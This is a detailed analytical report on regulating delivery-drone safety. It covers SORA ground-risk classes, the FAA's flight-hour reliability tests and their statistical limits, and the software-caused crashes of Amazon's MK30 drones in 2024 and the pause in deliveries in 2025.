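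SORA has 17 safety objectives, covering the operator, its staff, the drone's design, maintenance, weather and outside services such as communications. Each requires low, medium or high robustness. Robustness depends on how effective a measure is and how certain the regulator can be that it works. The weaker of the two decides the grade, so an excellent system with poor evidence gets a low one.

At level IV, the UK CAA asks for high robustness for operating procedures and for the drone's ability to cope with bad weather, but only medium robustness for designing the drone with safety and reliability in mind. At level V, the design needs high robustness too. In general, EASA accepts the applicant's declaration for low assurance, usually requires supporting evidence for medium, and requires the authority or a body it designates to verify the claim for high.

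In the EU, the step from level III to level IV is especially important because EASA itself should then verify the drone's design and issue a report. At the three lowest levels, a national authority may accept the designer's statement that the design complies. At levels V and VI, EASA should issue a type certificate. Demonstrating the underlying crash rate is a separate problem, which a company solves mostly by flying enough hours.

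Large delivery services keep their costs down by having one pilot fly several drones at once. UK SORA does not by itself cover this, so a delivery company in the UK would need to make an additional application. The CAA also has to approve the specific areas for flights out of sight, so the company cannot assess one typical suburb and then add others on its own authority. This describes the UK text before an amendment that the CAA scheduled for 1 October 2026.

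### Where one block of flats changes the answer

SORA uses the highest population density below the flight, so its result depends heavily on how finely the map divides the ground. For flights below 500 feet, EASA recommends squares 200 metres across. Cernan, Denele and Markert argue in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* that squares this small exaggerate the risk in thinly populated places. A single house with four residents gives a density of 4 people per square kilometre with 1 km squares, but 100 with 200-metre squares. In one of their examples, the finer map moves a drone from level III to level IV although the population is the same.

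Two employees of a consultancy and one of a drone operator wrote the paper, so they had an interest in easier approvals, but their arithmetic is correct. They proposed averaging the population density of each map square with that of its eight neighbours, and lowering the ground risk class if the average falls into a lower band. EASA's later text still uses the highest density.

In suburbs, the problem comes more from blocks of flats than from lone houses. A block with just over 200 residents in one square takes the density above 5,000 people per square kilometre. The example drone would then need a type certificate in the EU instead of a design report, even if the rest of the suburb were unchanged. Its operator could avoid this by flying around the block, which is sensible if the people there are exposed but reduces the risk much less if nearly all of them are indoors under several floors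 of concrete.

Another criticism comes from Andrew Shelley's New Zealand-based analysis, summarised in C-UAS Hub's *Ground Risk Model for UAVs*. Shelley argues that SORA's ground risk keeps rising in cases where the probability of a death does not, and proposes finer population categories. Both criticisms concern the boundaries between classes rather than the formula. A regulator has to put the boundaries somewhere, but it should let a company just on the wrong side of one present its own calculation, as EASA does.

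### The FAA's use of limits and conditions

The American law on exemptions, section 44807, sets no equivalent figure for deaths per flight hour. Instead, the FAA uses its judgement to set conditions on the operation. Its ordinary rules for business drones also set conditions, which Jiang and colleagues described in 2020 as barring flight over people and requiring drones to stay within sight. Its proposed rule for routine flight out of sight would also tie an operator's obligations to categories of population density.

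Conditions on flights are much easier to enforce than a target death rate. An inspector can check a flight log to see whether a drone flew over a school at lunchtime, but nobody can directly observe a rate of one death per million hours. Even at 6,000 flights a day, a fleet would need almost two years to fly a million hours, and one death or none in that time would prove little about the true rate.

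Outsiders can't tell from the conditions how much risk the FAA has accepted. SORA's tables make it easier to compare approvals, including across companies. The tables can look more precise than their inputs justify, but outsiders can at least challenge a published number. This is a reason to publish a risk target alongside the conditions.

### Per flight hour, per delivery or per resident

Measuring deaths per flight hour is convenient because engineers also measure failures per hour, and it lets a regulator compare drones that do different jobs. It is less suited to deliveries. If most crashes happen while a drone is descending into a garden, a company with short flights will cause more deaths per flight hour than one with long flights, even if both cause the same small number of deaths per parcel. EASA notes that authorities can measure deaths per take-off instead. In the worked example,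 the risk is one death per 13 million deliveries.

Neither measure limits the total number of deaths. Under SORA, a company that flies ten times as often stays in the same class, although it should expect ten times as many deaths. Jiang and colleagues considered this the main gap in the drone rules of 2020, and SORA version 2.5 still has an hourly target. They proposed measuring both the expected deaths in an area over a year and the yearly chance of death for one person who stays at a given spot. The Netherlands limits that yearly chance to one in a million in populated areas around airports, transport routes and hazardous installations.

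A busy route shows why the distinction matters. Suppose 200 drones a day fly over a house at 67 mph, with the same crash rate as before, and crashes are spread evenly across a strip 100 metres wide. Suppose also that half of the people struck die. Each kilometre of the route would have about 0.07 crashes a year, and a crash there would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting any particular spot in the strip. Somebody who was always outdoors at one spot would have a 7 in a million chance of being killed each year, seven times the Dutch limit. For somebody outdoors there 20% of the time, the chance would be 1.4 in a million.

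The average resident faces far less risk. At the example's density, a base making 1,000 deliveries a day across 175 square miles would serve an area with about 680,000 people, whose average risk would be about 4 in 100 million a year. Both results come from a drone that more than meets SORA's hourly target, so meeting the target does not protect the people under the busiest routes. Spreading flights over more streets would lower their risk, but expected deaths would stay about the same if those streets were equally populated.

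Jiang and colleagues distinguish between people who benefit directly from a flight and third parties who don't. A customer waiting for a parcel has chosen to take some of the risk, but the neighbours under the route have not, and they may never order anything. Fairness is therefore a good reason to limit the risk to each resident as well as the total risk.

### Aeroplanes or vans as the benchmark

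JARUS, EASA and the UK CAA all use the risk from crewed aviation as their benchmark. The argument for this is that the public already accepts that risk, and it makes no difference to a person on the ground whether the aircraft that hits them had a pilot on board. But the benchmark figure depends on old accident data. The UK CAA is working with JARUS to update the data and is checking the assumptions behind the target. It also plans to publish target figures for drones.

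The larger difficulty is that a fixed hourly risk allows more deaths as drones fly more. If Amazon made the 500 million deliveries a year that it wants by 2030, in flights of 15 minutes, its drones would fly 125 million hours a year. They would kill 125 people a year at the limit of SORA's target, or about 38 if they all had the same risk as the example drone. People may tolerate a certain hourly risk from aeroplanes only because few fly low over any one street, so they might not accept the same hourly risk from a delivery service.

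Delivery companies reasonably reply that delivering parcels by road also kills people. If driving causes, for illustration, one death per 100 million miles, the example drone's risk per delivery equals that of driving 7.5 miles. The drone is then safer than a customer's ten-mile round trip to a shop, but about 15 times more dangerous than a van on a full round driving an extra half-mile to drop off the parcel. The comparison therefore depends on which journey the drone replaces, and it doesn't apply to orders that people place only because delivery is so quick, since those replace no journey.

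Road deaths include drivers, who chose to travel, while anyone killed by a delivery drone would be on the ground. The FAA's test for an exemption also leaves little room for offsetting drone deaths against road deaths avoided. Fewer car journeys could count as a public benefit, but the company must still pass the separate safety test. Road comparisons are more useful for deciding whether drone delivery is worth having than for deciding how reliable a particular drone must be.

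## Showing reliability by flight hours

The crash rate is the least certain number in the risk calculation, and the most direct way to estimate it is to fly the drone and count the failures. The FAA's main method of certifying small drones, durability and reliability testing, is based on this idea. A company flies its drone for an agreed number of hours in conditions like those of its planned service, and the design passes if it has no disqualifying failure. The test can expose a drone that fails every few hundred hours, but passing it is much weaker evidence against a rare software fault that could bring down many drones at once.

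### The test flights

Passing the flight-hour test leads to a type certificate. The FAA's standards for aeroplanes and helicopters don't suit most drones, so the agency treats them as a "special class" and publishes criteria for each design. Its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2, the predecessor of the MK30, apply only to that model, and Amazon would have to submit a new application to use them for another.

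Only drones that the FAA considers "low-risk" are eligible. According to ASSURE's FAA-sponsored study *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), the drone must have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, stay at or below 400 feet, and avoid open-air crowds and known icing. One pilot may fly up to 20 drones at a time. An 89-pound MK27-2 at its top cruising speed of 60 knots has about 14,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, so "low-risk" includes aircraft that could easily kill someone.

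The company first describes its planned service, and this description determines the tests. The test flights must cover the full range of distances, weights, temperatures, winds and weather, including the worst combinations, on a mix of routes that resembles the planned service. The company cannot rely on exceptionally skilled pilots, do extra maintenance or use better ground equipment than the minimum it specifies. Once a drone begins the test, the company must report all of its flights, including any that go badly.

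The standards body ASTM turned the FAA's requirements into a flight programme. Its *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) requires at least three aircraft, with the same hardware and software throughout. The aircraft must make at least three flights at each of several extremes, such as the highest and lowest temperatures, and at least one in the strongest permitted wind. If one pilot is to control ten drones in service, ten drones must fly a complete mission at the same time.

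### Failures that disqualify a drone

A drone fails if it goes out of control, leaves the area meant to contain it, makes an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area, or suffers a "loss of flight". Loss of flight means the drone doesn't complete its flight and landing as planned. This includes any collision and any parachute descent outside the recovery area. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures was acceptable, the FAA answered that no percentage was.

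The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, argued that a precautionary landing in a safe place shouldn't invalidate the test. The FAA still counts any unplanned landing outside a designated area as a failure, so one of Amazon's safe contingent landings on a customer's lawn would count as one.

This makes the test cautious, since many disqualifying failures would hurt nobody. But a test with no failures can't show what share of failures would be harmless, so the FAA needs other evidence to turn a failure rate into the crash rate used in the risk calculation.

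### Failures caused on purpose

The company must also deliberately cause likely failures. In these tests, the drone may abandon its flight as long as it stays under control and inside its area. In ASTM's programme, the testers disable a motor at maximum weight during a critical phase of flight. They cut the command link during take-off, landing and the transitions to and from forward flight, then do the same with satellite positioning. They also lock control surfaces at full deflection and switch off the control station. If one pilot will fly several drones, at least three must fail at once, and at least one of those failures must require the pilot to act.

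These tests cover emergencies that might not occur in thousands of ordinary flight hours, but most involve equipment that stops working. A sensor that keeps working but gives a wrong reading can be more dangerous, because the software may act on that reading. The company must also test any other failure it has identified as likely, so the tests include a false height reading only if the company anticipates it.

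These tests don't cover parts whose failure would inevitably bring the drone down, such as a main wing support, so the company has to set inspections or replacement times for them. In response to a comment from EASA, the FAA said the criteria also don't require a functional test of emergency recovery systems. ASTM does ask for a demonstration of the parachute or an equivalent if the drone cannot fly with one motor disabled. A regulator that gives a company credit for a parachute in the risk calculation should require the company to show that it works.

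### The software requirement

The criteria require the company to test all software that may affect safe operation, track every change for as long as the software is in use, and record defects.

In comments to the FAA, EASA suggested a structured development process for critical software, and two individuals asked the agency to require DO-178C, the usual standard for software in crewed aircraft. The FAA declined, arguing that successful tests of the whole aircraft give enough confidence in the components for a low-risk drone, and that examining the development process would go into more detail than it intended. Companies may still use DO-178C.

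### How the FAA sets the hours

The FAA first proposed to base the required hours on the population density under the drone. It dropped this proposal because a route through a city might follow a park where few people are exposed, while an industrial area with almost no residents can be crowded during working hours. The final criteria base the hours on the operating environment the company describes. A drone spraying crops in the countryside needs fewer hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city.

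The published criteria don't include the required number of flight hours, however. That number depends on the "means of compliance", a document the FAA accepts for each applicant. One commenter asked the agency to explain how the hours relate to the environment, so that it would treat all applicants equally. The FAA gave the countryside example but no formula. According to ASSURE, the switch away from population density also made it harder for companies to plan their budgets and tests. Without knowing the hours, outsiders can't calculate what failure rate a certificate supports.

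### The first certificates

The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* lists notices of criteria for 12 designs, including Amazon's MK27-2, Zipline's Sparrow and Wing's Hummingbird. These criteria define the test but do not show that a design has passed it. The Hummingbird's criteria took effect on 12 February 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024).

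At least two of the 12 designs have received certificates. The first was the Matternet M2, a four-rotor drone that carries up to 4.4 pounds for up to 12.4 miles. Matternet (2022) announced in September 2022 that the M2 was the first non-military unmanned aircraft to receive a US type certificate, after a four-year evaluation. The company said this "proves the safety and reliability" of the M2, but that claim is too strong without the number of hours flown. *How Matternet’s drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification*, by the company's law firm, Hogan Lovells, gives a rough figure of thousands of flights in a wide variety of conditions.

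The M2 could deliver packages before it was certified. AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate* reported that it was already flying commercially under an exemption during the evaluation. The certificate alone didn't permit flight beyond visual line of sight. UPS Flight Forward received separate permission to fly the M2 that way a year later, according to the FAA (2023).

The FAA granted a type certificate to the Airobotics Optimus-1EX, a drone for emergency response and data collection, in September 2023. Its maker called it the second unmanned aircraft to receive one, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA grants Type Certificate for Airobotics' emergency response and data collection 'drone-in-a-box'* (2023). Drone News Africa reported that Matternet has since obtained the first amendment to any drone's type certificate, after improving the M2's hardware and software.

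The process has been slow, often for reasons other than flying. ASSURE's researchers followed several applicants for 23 months. The FAA had estimated that the whole process would take 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the main flight tests. Reviews of a single document sometimes took more than three months, and applicants had to rewrite documents when the FAA changed its templates. Some applicants gave up. Amazon applied for its certificate in October 2017 and waited more than four years just for the final criteria. Less than three years later, it had permission to deliver with the MK30, a drone the criteria don't cover.

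### What failure-free hours prove

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per flight hour. If it stays constant and failures are independent, the chance of flying T hours without one is:

> chance of no failures = e^(−failure rate × T)

The higher a drone's failure rate, the less likely it is to complete a test of T flight hours without a failure. That chance is 5% when the rate is 3.00/T failures per hour. This rate is the 95% upper bound, because a drone with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. The upper bound rises to 4.74/T if the test has one failure and 6.30/T if it has two.

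A test of 1,000 hours without a failure therefore supports only a claim of fewer than 0.003 failures per hour, or one every 333 hours. Matternet's "thousands of flights" could have totaled about 1,000 hours, since 4,000 flights of 15 minutes take that long. At that failure rate, a fleet flying 1,500 hours a day, roughly Amazon's volume in November 2026, would have 4.5 failures a day. The drone's true failure rate might be far lower, but a test this short couldn't show that.

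The drone in the previous section's worked example crashed once every 10,000 hours, a rate of 0.0001 per hour. An operator needs 30,000 flight hours without a crash to show that a drone does better than this. Three test drones that each flew four hours a day would take almost seven years to reach that total, while the fleet flying 1,500 hours a day would take 20 days. A large service can therefore produce impressive statistics quickly, but only after a regulator has allowed it to fly over the public.

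Counting failures still takes far fewer flight hours than counting deaths. Europe's target allows the example drone about one crash every 3,000 hours, and 9,000 hours without a crash would be enough to show that it does better. Showing it from deaths alone would take three million hours without a death, or about five and a half years for the same fleet.

A rule that allows no failures requires the fewest hours but often rejects good drones. The table compares three tests that could each show a failure rate below one per 10,000 hours. The last column gives the chance that a much better drone, one that fails once every 50,000 hours, would pass.

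| Failures allowed | Hours required | Days for a fleet flying 1,500 hours a day | Chance that the better drone passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 20 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 42 | 87% |

A company with a large test fleet has little reason to choose the shortest test, because 22 more days of flying would greatly reduce its risk of failing by bad luck, though one with a small fleet may prefer to accept that risk.

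Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A drone that fails once every 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-hour test, but a 75% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Restarting the test is reasonable if the company has found and fixed the cause of the failure. The Small UAV Coalition wanted companies that had done this to keep the hours they had already flown. The FAA disagreed, saying it wanted a successful accumulation of hours and did not intend to require analysis. A fair compromise would be to keep the earlier hours but count the failure, using 4.74/T rather than 3/T as the upper bound on the failure rate.

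### Hours on an older design

These bounds apply to the design that flew the hours. If a company changes the software, its earlier hours are good evidence only about the parts of the drone that the change cannot affect. A service that updates its software every month could have flown for years but have only a few weeks of flying on the current version.

EASA told the FAA that a test requiring many flight hours would discourage design changes. The FAA replied that the normal rules for changing a certificated aircraft applied, and that it was developing procedures for drones certificated through such tests. A company that must repeat 1,000 hours for each correction may put off corrections that would make the drone safer. But a regulator that waives the hours needs another way to find out whether the change is safe.

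The failure rate may also rise with age. If 1,000 new drones fly a total of 10,000 hours, each averages only ten hours, too little to show failures from worn motors or cracked wings. The criteria therefore require a separate fatigue test and a life limit for the airframe.

### Conditions the test barely covers

How much flight hours show about reliability depends on the conditions in which the drone flies them. On Amazon's timetable, the MK30 takes 27 seconds to descend to a customer's garden. A test of 4,000 deliveries lasting 1,000 hours would include only 30 hours of these descents, when the drone is closest to people, trees and cables. Long flights with few deliveries would accumulate hours faster but provide less evidence about the descent, which is the most difficult part. A regulator should therefore require a minimum number of deliveries as well as hours.

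Tests under extreme conditions provide even less evidence of reliability. If a drone completes three flights at its lowest permitted temperature, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing such a flight is 63%. Three flights can show that the drone can fly in the cold, but not that it nearly always will. The same is true when testers deliberately cause a motor failure only once.

Ordinary weather can distort the results too. If 5% of a service's flights take place in rain, and a drone is 20 times as likely to fail in rain as in dry weather, slightly more than half of all failures would occur in rain. A company that tested only on dry days would see none of those failures, however many hours it flew.

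### One fault in every drone

The formula treats each flight hour as a separate trial. This is fairly realistic for motors, because each one wears out at its own pace, but it can be badly wrong for software. Software doesn't wear out, and a fault may have no effect until a particular combination of conditions occurs. Every drone running the same version has the same fault. When one fault makes several aircraft or sensors fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. This happened in December 2024, when two of Amazon's MK30s crashed.

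A fault might appear only in a kind of weather that covers the whole service area on one day in 100. A fleet flying 1,500 hours a day would complete the 30,000-hour test in 20 days, with an 82% chance of never flying in that weather. If it never did, the company would conclude with 95% confidence that its drones fail less than once every 10,000 hours.

If the service operates for 16.5 hours a day, as Amazon plans to in Florida, about 90 drones are in the air at any moment. Suppose the weather arrives, all 90 fail, and the company grounds the rest. That is 90 failures in an average of 150,000 flight hours, or one every 1,700 hours. The true rate is six times the limit the test appeared to establish.

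For this fault, the number of independent trials is the number of days, not flight hours. Twenty clean days can only rule out dangerous weather that comes more often than about one day in seven. Showing that it comes less than once a year would take about three years, and adding drones at the same sites would not shorten this. Flying at more sites would help if they had different weather. Eleven sites with unrelated weather would provide 220 site-days in the same 20 days, enough to rule out dangerous weather that comes to a typical site more often than about one day in 73.

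A regulator should therefore ask how many days, seasons, sites and software versions the hours cover. A thousand hours spread over a year in several climates may be better evidence about software than 30,000 hours in three weeks of June.

### When testing cannot be enough

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the limits of this kind of testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for failure rates much lower than a delivery drone needs. To show fewer than one failure per billion hours, a common target for catastrophic failures in passenger aircraft, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure. The fleet in the examples above would take more than 5,000 years to fly that many.

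Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways to reduce the testing needed. Engineers sometimes extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as they correct faults, but at such low failure rates this still requires far too much testing. They can also run several separately written versions of a program, so that a mistake in one version doesn't matter. This works only if the versions rarely fail together, and confirming that would take just as much testing.

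The first part of their argument doesn't rule out testing delivery drones, because 30,000 hours is achievable, but their warning about assuming independence does apply. A company that adds a second height sensor can't multiply the two sensors' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, since the same rain or software fault might cause both to give wrong readings.

Later researchers answered part of the objection with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with earlier evidence. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) applied a cautious version to self-driving cars in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*. In this version, an assessor states a limited prior belief and makes the least favourable assumption about everything else.

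Suppose engineers have good reason, before any test flights, to be 90% confident that a drone fails no more than once every 100,000 hours. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the drone fails just over once every 10,000 hours, since a drone that failed more often would be more likely to fail during the test. The engineers would then need about 8,300 hours of flight without a failure, instead of the usual 30,000, to be 95% confident that the drone fails no more than once every 10,000 hours. If they began only 50% confident, they would need about 33,000 hours.

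Bayesian methods are useful because a regulator usually knows something about a new drone before testing. But how much they reduce the required test hours depends almost entirely on that prior evidence, which the company has a strong incentive to overstate. The calculation also treats the test hours as independent, so it can't account for a shared software fault.

### Examining the design

Design assurance, the usual approach for passenger aircraft, can provide some of that prior evidence. Engineers first assess what would happen if each function failed. The worse the consequences, the lower the failure rate must be. Under EASA's rules for vertical take-off aircraft, an example given by the International Federation of Airworthiness, minor failures may occur once in a thousand flight hours, but catastrophic failures in the most demanding category are limited to one in a billion.

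The engineers then try to show that the design meets these limits. They check whether one fault could disable both a system and its backup, and whether the written requirements cover every situation the aircraft should handle. For critical software, they also check that every requirement is implemented in code, that all the code can be traced to a requirement, and that the tests cover both. The checks are more rigorous where a mistake would have worse consequences.

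The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, asked the FAA to hold the MK27-2's systems to the safety standard for large airliners. The FAA considered the usual system safety analysis inappropriate because the drone was smaller and less complex than a crewed aircraft. The argument about size is sound, as a falling drone will normally kill far fewer people than an airliner. Complexity is a weaker reason, because a drone that avoids aircraft, inspects a garden and chooses its own emergency landing place depends on software for decisions that pilots make in simpler aircraft.

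A drone with two height sensors could fly thousands of hours in good weather without a problem, and those hours would not reveal that heavy rain makes both sensors give the same wrong reading. Without waiting for a flight in heavy rain, an engineer reviewing the design could ask what happens when both sensors are wrong, whether the software has a third source to compare them with, and whether a false reading could make it shut off the motors in the air.

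The review could also miss the fault. If the sensor's manufacturer wrongly claims that it works in rain, the engineers may write that into the requirements, and the software may meet every one. A single flight in heavy rain might expose the mistake. Flight tests are also better than reviews at finding loose connectors, bad maintenance instructions and unexpected interactions between parts, because nobody has to anticipate them.

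Full design assurance to airliner standards would add a lot of cost to a 14-pound drone for little gain in safety. But the FAA could require a much smaller analysis, limited to faults that could affect every drone in a fleet at the same time. Flight hours provide the weakest evidence about these faults, and the consequences of such faults grow with the size of the service. For a fleet with 90 drones in the air, the analysis is worth the cost even if each drone on its own is low-risk.

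## Checking a software update: the Pendleton crashes and the 2025 grounding

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, because updated software gave them a wrong altitude and they shut off their motors in mid-air. Flight hours on the previous version could not have revealed this fault, so each time a company changes its drone's software, a regulator has to decide what new evidence to ask for. A month after the crashes, Amazon paused all customer deliveries to change the MK30's software again, and the FAA's response gives some idea of how the agency decides.

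### Two crashes, four minutes apart

The fullest account is a Bloomberg article that Claims Journal reprinted as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Shortly before 10 a.m., the first MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet it cut power to all six propellers, and the fall destroyed it. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same thing at 183 feet, above the taxiway. One of the two caught fire on the ground, according to GeekWire.

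A free fall from 217 feet takes about 3.7 seconds and ends at about 80 mph, ignoring air resistance. An MK30 that has dropped its package weighs 78 pounds, so it would hit the ground with about 17,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, easily enough to kill someone. Even a remote pilot who noticed immediately would have had less than four seconds to restart the motors and regain control. The wings couldn't hold the drone up because it was coming down vertically with little forward speed.

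### How a wrong height stops the motors

Lidar measures height by timing a laser pulse on its way to the ground and back. From 217 feet, the round trip takes less than half a microsecond. A raindrop or speck of dust just below the sensor can also reflect some of the light, and that reflection arrives much sooner. If the software uses that reflection instead of the one from the ground, the calculated height falls to almost zero even though the drone has not moved.

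The software also tracks the stage of the flight and turns off the motors when it registers a landing. This is sensible on the ground, since spinning propellers can injure people. In December, according to the NTSB documents that Bloomberg cites, false lidar readings led the software to register a landing while the drones were still in the air, and it shut down the propellers.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record of the accident, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. The motors themselves had not failed. What the update changed is less clear. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* describes it as a tweak that increased the sensors' sensitivity. That would fit the improper altitude indication, because a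 more sensitive lidar can pick up fainter reflections from water in the air as well as from the ground.

In January 2025 Amazon spokesperson Sam Stephenson said that the MK30 responds safely to unknown events "in a known way" and that its overall architecture had "performed as expected", according to UAS Vision's *Amazon Pauses Drone Deliveries for Software Changes after Oregon Test Crash*. These remarks are hard to reconcile with a drone that turns off its motors at 217 feet. If the height reading suddenly dropped from about 200 feet to zero, the software could have rejected it as physically impossible. A reading that drifted down slowly would have been harder to catch, but the drones had only just begun to land, so even a simple timer would have given grounds to doubt the reading.

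The FAA describes the MK30's camera and avionics system as having "redundancy for critical systems", but spare hardware offers little protection against this kind of fault. Amazon tests whether a backup flight computer can take over when the main one fails, but a backup running the same software on the same false reading would also register a landing.

### The contact switches on the older drone

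Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also used lidar, but it had two metal prongs on its underside as well. These squat switches, which are common in aircraft landing gear, push in when the aircraft touches the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the MK27's navigation system confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed.

Suppose each sensor gives a false landing signal once in 10,000 descents, independently of the others. A drone that relies on one sensor would then shut down in the air once in 10,000 descents, while a drone that needs two of three sensors to agree would do so about three times in 100 million. The real benefit would be smaller, because mud or ice could jam both switches at once. But rain that confuses a laser doesn't push in a metal prong, and having sensors that fail for different reasons matters more than having many of them.

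The MK30 has no squat switches. Bloomberg could not establish why, but it suggested that Amazon may have wanted to reduce cost and weight. One source pointed out that Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops its packages from the air and normally touches down only on its launch pad. This explains why Amazon might have cared less about detecting a landing on a lawn, but not why it gave up a safeguard at the base, where every normal flight ends and where both drones were trying to land.

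Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that regulators had reviewed and validated the design, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors. She also said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident.

The reply leaves out when Amazon replicated the switches. If it did so before December 2024, the replacement failed to prevent two crashes. If it did so afterwards, the drones that crashed lacked a safeguard that might have prevented the crashes. Kudrna also said that Amazon had used multiple sensor inputs to rule out accidents caused by an errant lidar reading, which suggests that at least part of the protection was added after the crashes. She declined to describe how the system works.

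Under the rule that Bloomberg's source described, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors, though Amazon is right that nobody can be certain what the MK27's switches would have done on a different aircraft. "Eliminate" is also too strong a word for what multiple inputs do, unless Amazon can show that the same conditions won't cause errors in several of them at once. Heavy rain or dust, for example, may cause errors in both a downward-facing camera and the lidar.

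### Did rain confuse the sensor?

In January 2025, Bloomberg linked the crashes to light rain. In May, citing NTSB documents, it added that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. heise online's *Drone crashes*, relaying Bloomberg's report, also said both crashes happened in rainy weather, but noted that Amazon had left open whether drizzle was the cause. FLYING later reported that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day.

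The two outlets may have relied on different documents. The NTSB puts its findings in a final report and the evidence behind them in a docket, which can include statements from the operator. Bloomberg doesn't specify which documents it read. The record that RecallCheck copied, numbered WPR25LA063, doesn't settle the matter. Its probable cause mentions the software update and the altitude but not rain. It lists the weather as "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), which means that visibility was good enough to fly by eye, but light rain can fall in such conditions.

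The finding that there was no rain may also be less certain than it sounds. For a crash at the same range in February 2025, the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* uses a weather observation made a nautical mile away, 20 minutes after the accident. Nobody from the agency travelled to the scene. If investigators worked the same way in December, they could have missed a brief shower over the drones. But that would not explain why the report, as FLYING describes it, found no rain all day.

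The software update is well established as the cause because all the accounts agree on it, but rain is only a plausible trigger. It would help to know how many times drones with the new software had landed before that morning. If these were among the first landings, a simple programming mistake could explain both crashes without rain. If dozens of drones had already landed safely in dry weather, something about the conditions that morning probably mattered.

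Whether it was raining affects what Amazon needed to fix. If rain was the trigger, engineers could filter out reflections from raindrops and test the result in rain. If it was dry, a rain filter might leave the real fault in place.

### The pause of 17 January

Amazon continued to deliver to customers in Texas and Arizona for a month after the crashes. Whether that was reasonable depends on the software those drones were running. FLYING describes the December flights as tests of an upgrade, so the customer fleet may still have had the older version. If it had the new one, Amazon was flying over homes with software that had just brought down two aircraft. In a January statement, Stephenson did not say which version the customer fleet had, only that Prime Air had continued to deliver safely and within federal rules.

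On 17 January 2025, Amazon paused commercial deliveries, saying it would resume them once it had finished changing the drone's software and the FAA had approved the changes. According to Stephenson, the December crashes were "not the primary reason" for the pause. NBC Connecticut's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries after two-month pause* reports that by the time deliveries resumed, Amazon was describing the crashes as unrelated to the pause. That is a stronger claim, because under the earlier account the crashes could still have been a secondary reason.

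During the pause, Amazon explained in more detail that dust had sometimes interfered with one of the MK30's altitude sensors on flights near Phoenix. In extremely rare cases, it said, this could have given the drone a wrong reading of its height above the ground. Amazon also said that it had never had an actual safety issue with the sensor and that some people had misunderstood a normal engineering process. The safety claim can be true only if it is limited to dust or to customer flights, because a wrong altitude reading had destroyed at least one MK30 the month before the pause.

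The dust problem was in some ways more worrying than the December fault, because it affected drones that were already flying over homes. Amazon deserves credit for finding it in flight data and stopping flights before a drone crashed. Testing at Pendleton was unlikely to reveal the problem, since Amazon expected more dust in Phoenix than elsewhere, and even in Phoenix the interference was rare.

Amazon's explanation for the pause is credible, but the two problems were probably closely related. Both produced a wrong height reading, and dust and rain can mislead a lidar in the same way. An engineer investigating either problem should have asked what else could make the drone register that it had landed while it was still in the air. The December crashes made that question urgent, whatever Amazon's main reason for the pause.

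### What the FAA approved in March

Bloomberg reported that the FAA approved Amazon's updates on 12 March, including changes to the altitude-sensing systems. But FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* quotes the FAA as saying it had approved a "demonstration test plan" that "validates numerous software updates". This could mean that the FAA agreed which tests Amazon should fly, or that it accepted the results, which would be much stronger evidence that the fix worked. Amazon's statement that the agency approved the updates supports the second reading, but the FAA's statement doesn't include the plan's criteria for passing.

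Deliveries probably restarted in the last full week of March, after a pause of nearly ten weeks. NBC Connecticut, carrying a CNBC report from about 1 April, wrote that they had resumed "last week", and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) also dates the return to March. FLYING later dated the restart to April, perhaps because Amazon announced it only on 31 March and most coverage followed in April.

It is harder to establish how much Amazon tested the fix. FLYING reported that Amazon evaluated its improvements across more than 5,000 test flights and mentioned 908 hours of test flying. But in a post during the pause, while it was still working on the improvements, Amazon had already given a total of 5,166 flights and 1,300 hours for the MK30's test programme. The 5,000 flights may therefore cover most of the MK30's history, with only some of them on the new software. The difference in hours also suggests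 that the two totals count different things.

Even if all 5,000 flights used the final version and none registered a false landing, they would only show with 95% confidence that the fault occurs in fewer than about one in 1,700 landings. A rate just under that limit would still cause three or four crashes a day at the roughly 6,000 daily flights that Amazon reached in November 2026. The true rate is surely much lower, but the evidence for that has to come from the design of the fix.

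Much of the testing that Amazon described also had little to do with altitude. Its staff put a crane and toy cars in the drone's way, flew an aeroplane and a helicopter at it, and simulated failures of its motors, propellers and main flight computer. These are valuable tests of other systems. Testing the altitude fix would mean feeding the drone a false height during its descent and checking that the motors kept running, but Amazon's public accounts don't mention such a test.

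### Other crashes at the range

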